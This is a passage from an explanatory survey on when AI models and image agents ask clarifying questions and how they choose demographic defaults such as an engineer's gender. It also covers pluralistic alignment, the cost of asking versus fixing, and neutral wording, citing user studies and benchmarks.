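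The person answering the questions worked from a list of intended scenes, so the experiment shows that an answer helps. It doesn't show that ordinary users have a gender in mind or want to be asked. Mehrabi and colleagues also expect clarification to make images more diverse, but the images will be as uniform as before if nearly everyone who asks for an engineer chooses a man.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an image agent from Google DeepMind that decides what to ask by combining two scores, one for how uncertain it is about a detail and one for how much the detail matters to the picture. In one example, a user requests a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, and the agent asks about the cuisine rather than the wood. It also shows its guesses as probabilities that the user can edit, such as a 9% chance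 that the breakfast is American.

That display comes close to reporting the distribution, but its probabilities come from a language model and describe the prompts the agent might write, not what the image generator would draw from the original prompt. An agent could therefore show a 20% chance that an engineer is a woman even if the generator would draw only men from the original prompt.

*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that lets users set and check the variety across a set of images. With prompts alone, one participant who wanted a range of doctors got crowds of diverse doctors instead of one doctor per picture. All the participants found the tool better than prompts for making an open-ended set more varied.

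### How often models ask, and whether users mind

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although many also flagged clear questions. When simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so at most about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

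The models in that test, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are old by now, and training can raise the low rate. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) that was trained to ask did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. But a high rate doesn't prove good judgement, because other agents with similar rates differed considerably in how well they told vague instructions from complete ones. Models also misjudge the user. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most asked too little as a conversation went on and tended to keep seeking clarification from users who refused to give it.

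Users seem to welcome useful questions. More than 90% of the people Hahn and colleagues surveyed expected such questions to help, and participants preferred the agent's images to ordinary ones in over 80% of 550 comparisons. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users answer by choosing among pictures. In a study with 128 people, ratings of how well the results matched their intentions were 19.8% higher than with manual prompting, and the workload was no greater.

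Being asked questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered at once or first asked two questions. People who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%.

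They accepted 60% of answers with faults in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of answers with faults elsewhere. Similarly, a user who has just answered a question about an engineer's gender may be less likely to notice that the story gives the engineer a stereotyped plot. The experiment didn't test this, and people may react differently to a question about gender or race than to one about installing a lock.

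### A range, a perspective or a population

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent different values and perspectives. Their main concern is opinions, but the definitions also fit invented people:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. For the engineer, this means offering a version with a man and one with a woman.
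- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a perspective or attribute that someone specifies. If the user asks for a woman engineer, the story has one.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a stated population would. Applied to the engineering workforce, it is the same as matching.

A steerable model can still produce a narrow range of outputs by default. A product that asks users questions has to be steerable so that their answers can change the output.

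Giving several answers can create what Sorensen and colleagues call false balance, where the answers look equally common or equally well supported when they aren't. For example, a male and a female engineer presented side by side can look equally typical even if 80% of engineers are men. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which for demographic traits would mean adding the base rate. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, and a rule requiring a minimum share of the population could leave out small groups such as non-binary engineers.

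Some researchers consider distributional pluralism essential for simulating a population, but point out that a general product such as ChatGPT has no obvious population to match. Giving several answers avoids having to choose a population, but the response must have room for them. A written answer often does, but a portrait of one engineer can't include every option. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives in one response, without separate models for different communities.

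### When a question is worth the time

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that in human conversations, people often seemed to be ambiguous on purpose, for brevity, and rarely asked about the ambiguity directly. A user who writes "an engineer" may not care about the engineer's gender and may find a question about it annoying. Race, age and place are usually unspecified too, and a model that asked about all of them would be tiring to use.

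The usual reply is that a model should ask only when the answer would change the result enough to matter. This is an old idea. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interactive software, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking its cost into account. In a simple version, asking saves the user time if

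$$q \times e \times f > c$$

where *q* is the probability that the user has an unstated preference, *e* the probability that the default gets it wrong, *f* the time needed to fix the mistake and *c* the time needed to answer.

Suppose a user takes 5 seconds to answer a question about a character's gender and 60 seconds to fix a story that gets it wrong. If 10% of users want a particular gender and the default is wrong for half of them, asking saves an average of 3 seconds of fixing but takes 5 seconds to answer. A letter about "my surgeon, Dr Novak" is different because the user always has a real person in mind. If the default is wrong a quarter of the time, asking saves an average of 15 seconds of fixing and still takes only 5 seconds to answer.

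Research on software agents also suggests that asking fewer questions can work just as well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. Its trained model matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1, by focusing on relevant information that users could supply.

But the formula counts only the user's time, so it doesn't justify a question for most requests for stories and stock pictures, even though the results together can give the public a distorted view of a profession. Asking selectively works well for the letter about Dr Novak, but the model still needs a default for the engineer, and the developer has to choose whether that default matches real proportions or another target.

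#### Nobody to ask

A publisher's program might request 1,000 stories overnight. If the model replies with a question, the program gets no story. The developer can prevent this by specifying in advance a distribution or a rule for leaving traits open. To keep notes out of the story itself, the model's software can return each assumption in a separate field, such as "gender: woman, chosen by default", and report the totals at the end.

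#### Which version comes first

A model that lists several answers has to put one first. In the example that PPC Land gives, "she is a doctor" comes before "he is a doctor", and Claude 3 Sonnet's list about the nurse also started with "she". If a program keeps only the first item, the order determines the whole output distribution. Shuffling the list prevents one version from always coming first, but someone still has to set the odds. The first engineer is a woman half the time if the odds are equal and 20% of the time if they are based on the workforce.

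#### Neutral wording

Leaving gender out to avoid the choice can skew the gender mix among the characters that still have one. In the animal stories covered by UW News, nearly all the characters with a gender were male. An auditor should therefore report both the share of neutral characters and the gender mix among the rest.

Neutral text may not stay neutral either. *ProText* (2026) found that models rewriting texts that had no gendered pronouns sometimes added them, following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For less stereotyped terms such as "healthcare worker", they made the person a man more often than a woman. If one model writes a neutral story and another shortens or illustrates it, the second can add a gender. A developer can prevent some of this by telling the second model that the gender is open and checking the final version. A realistic portrait can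 rarely be neutral, though, so the developer has to ask the user, offer several pictures or choose a default.
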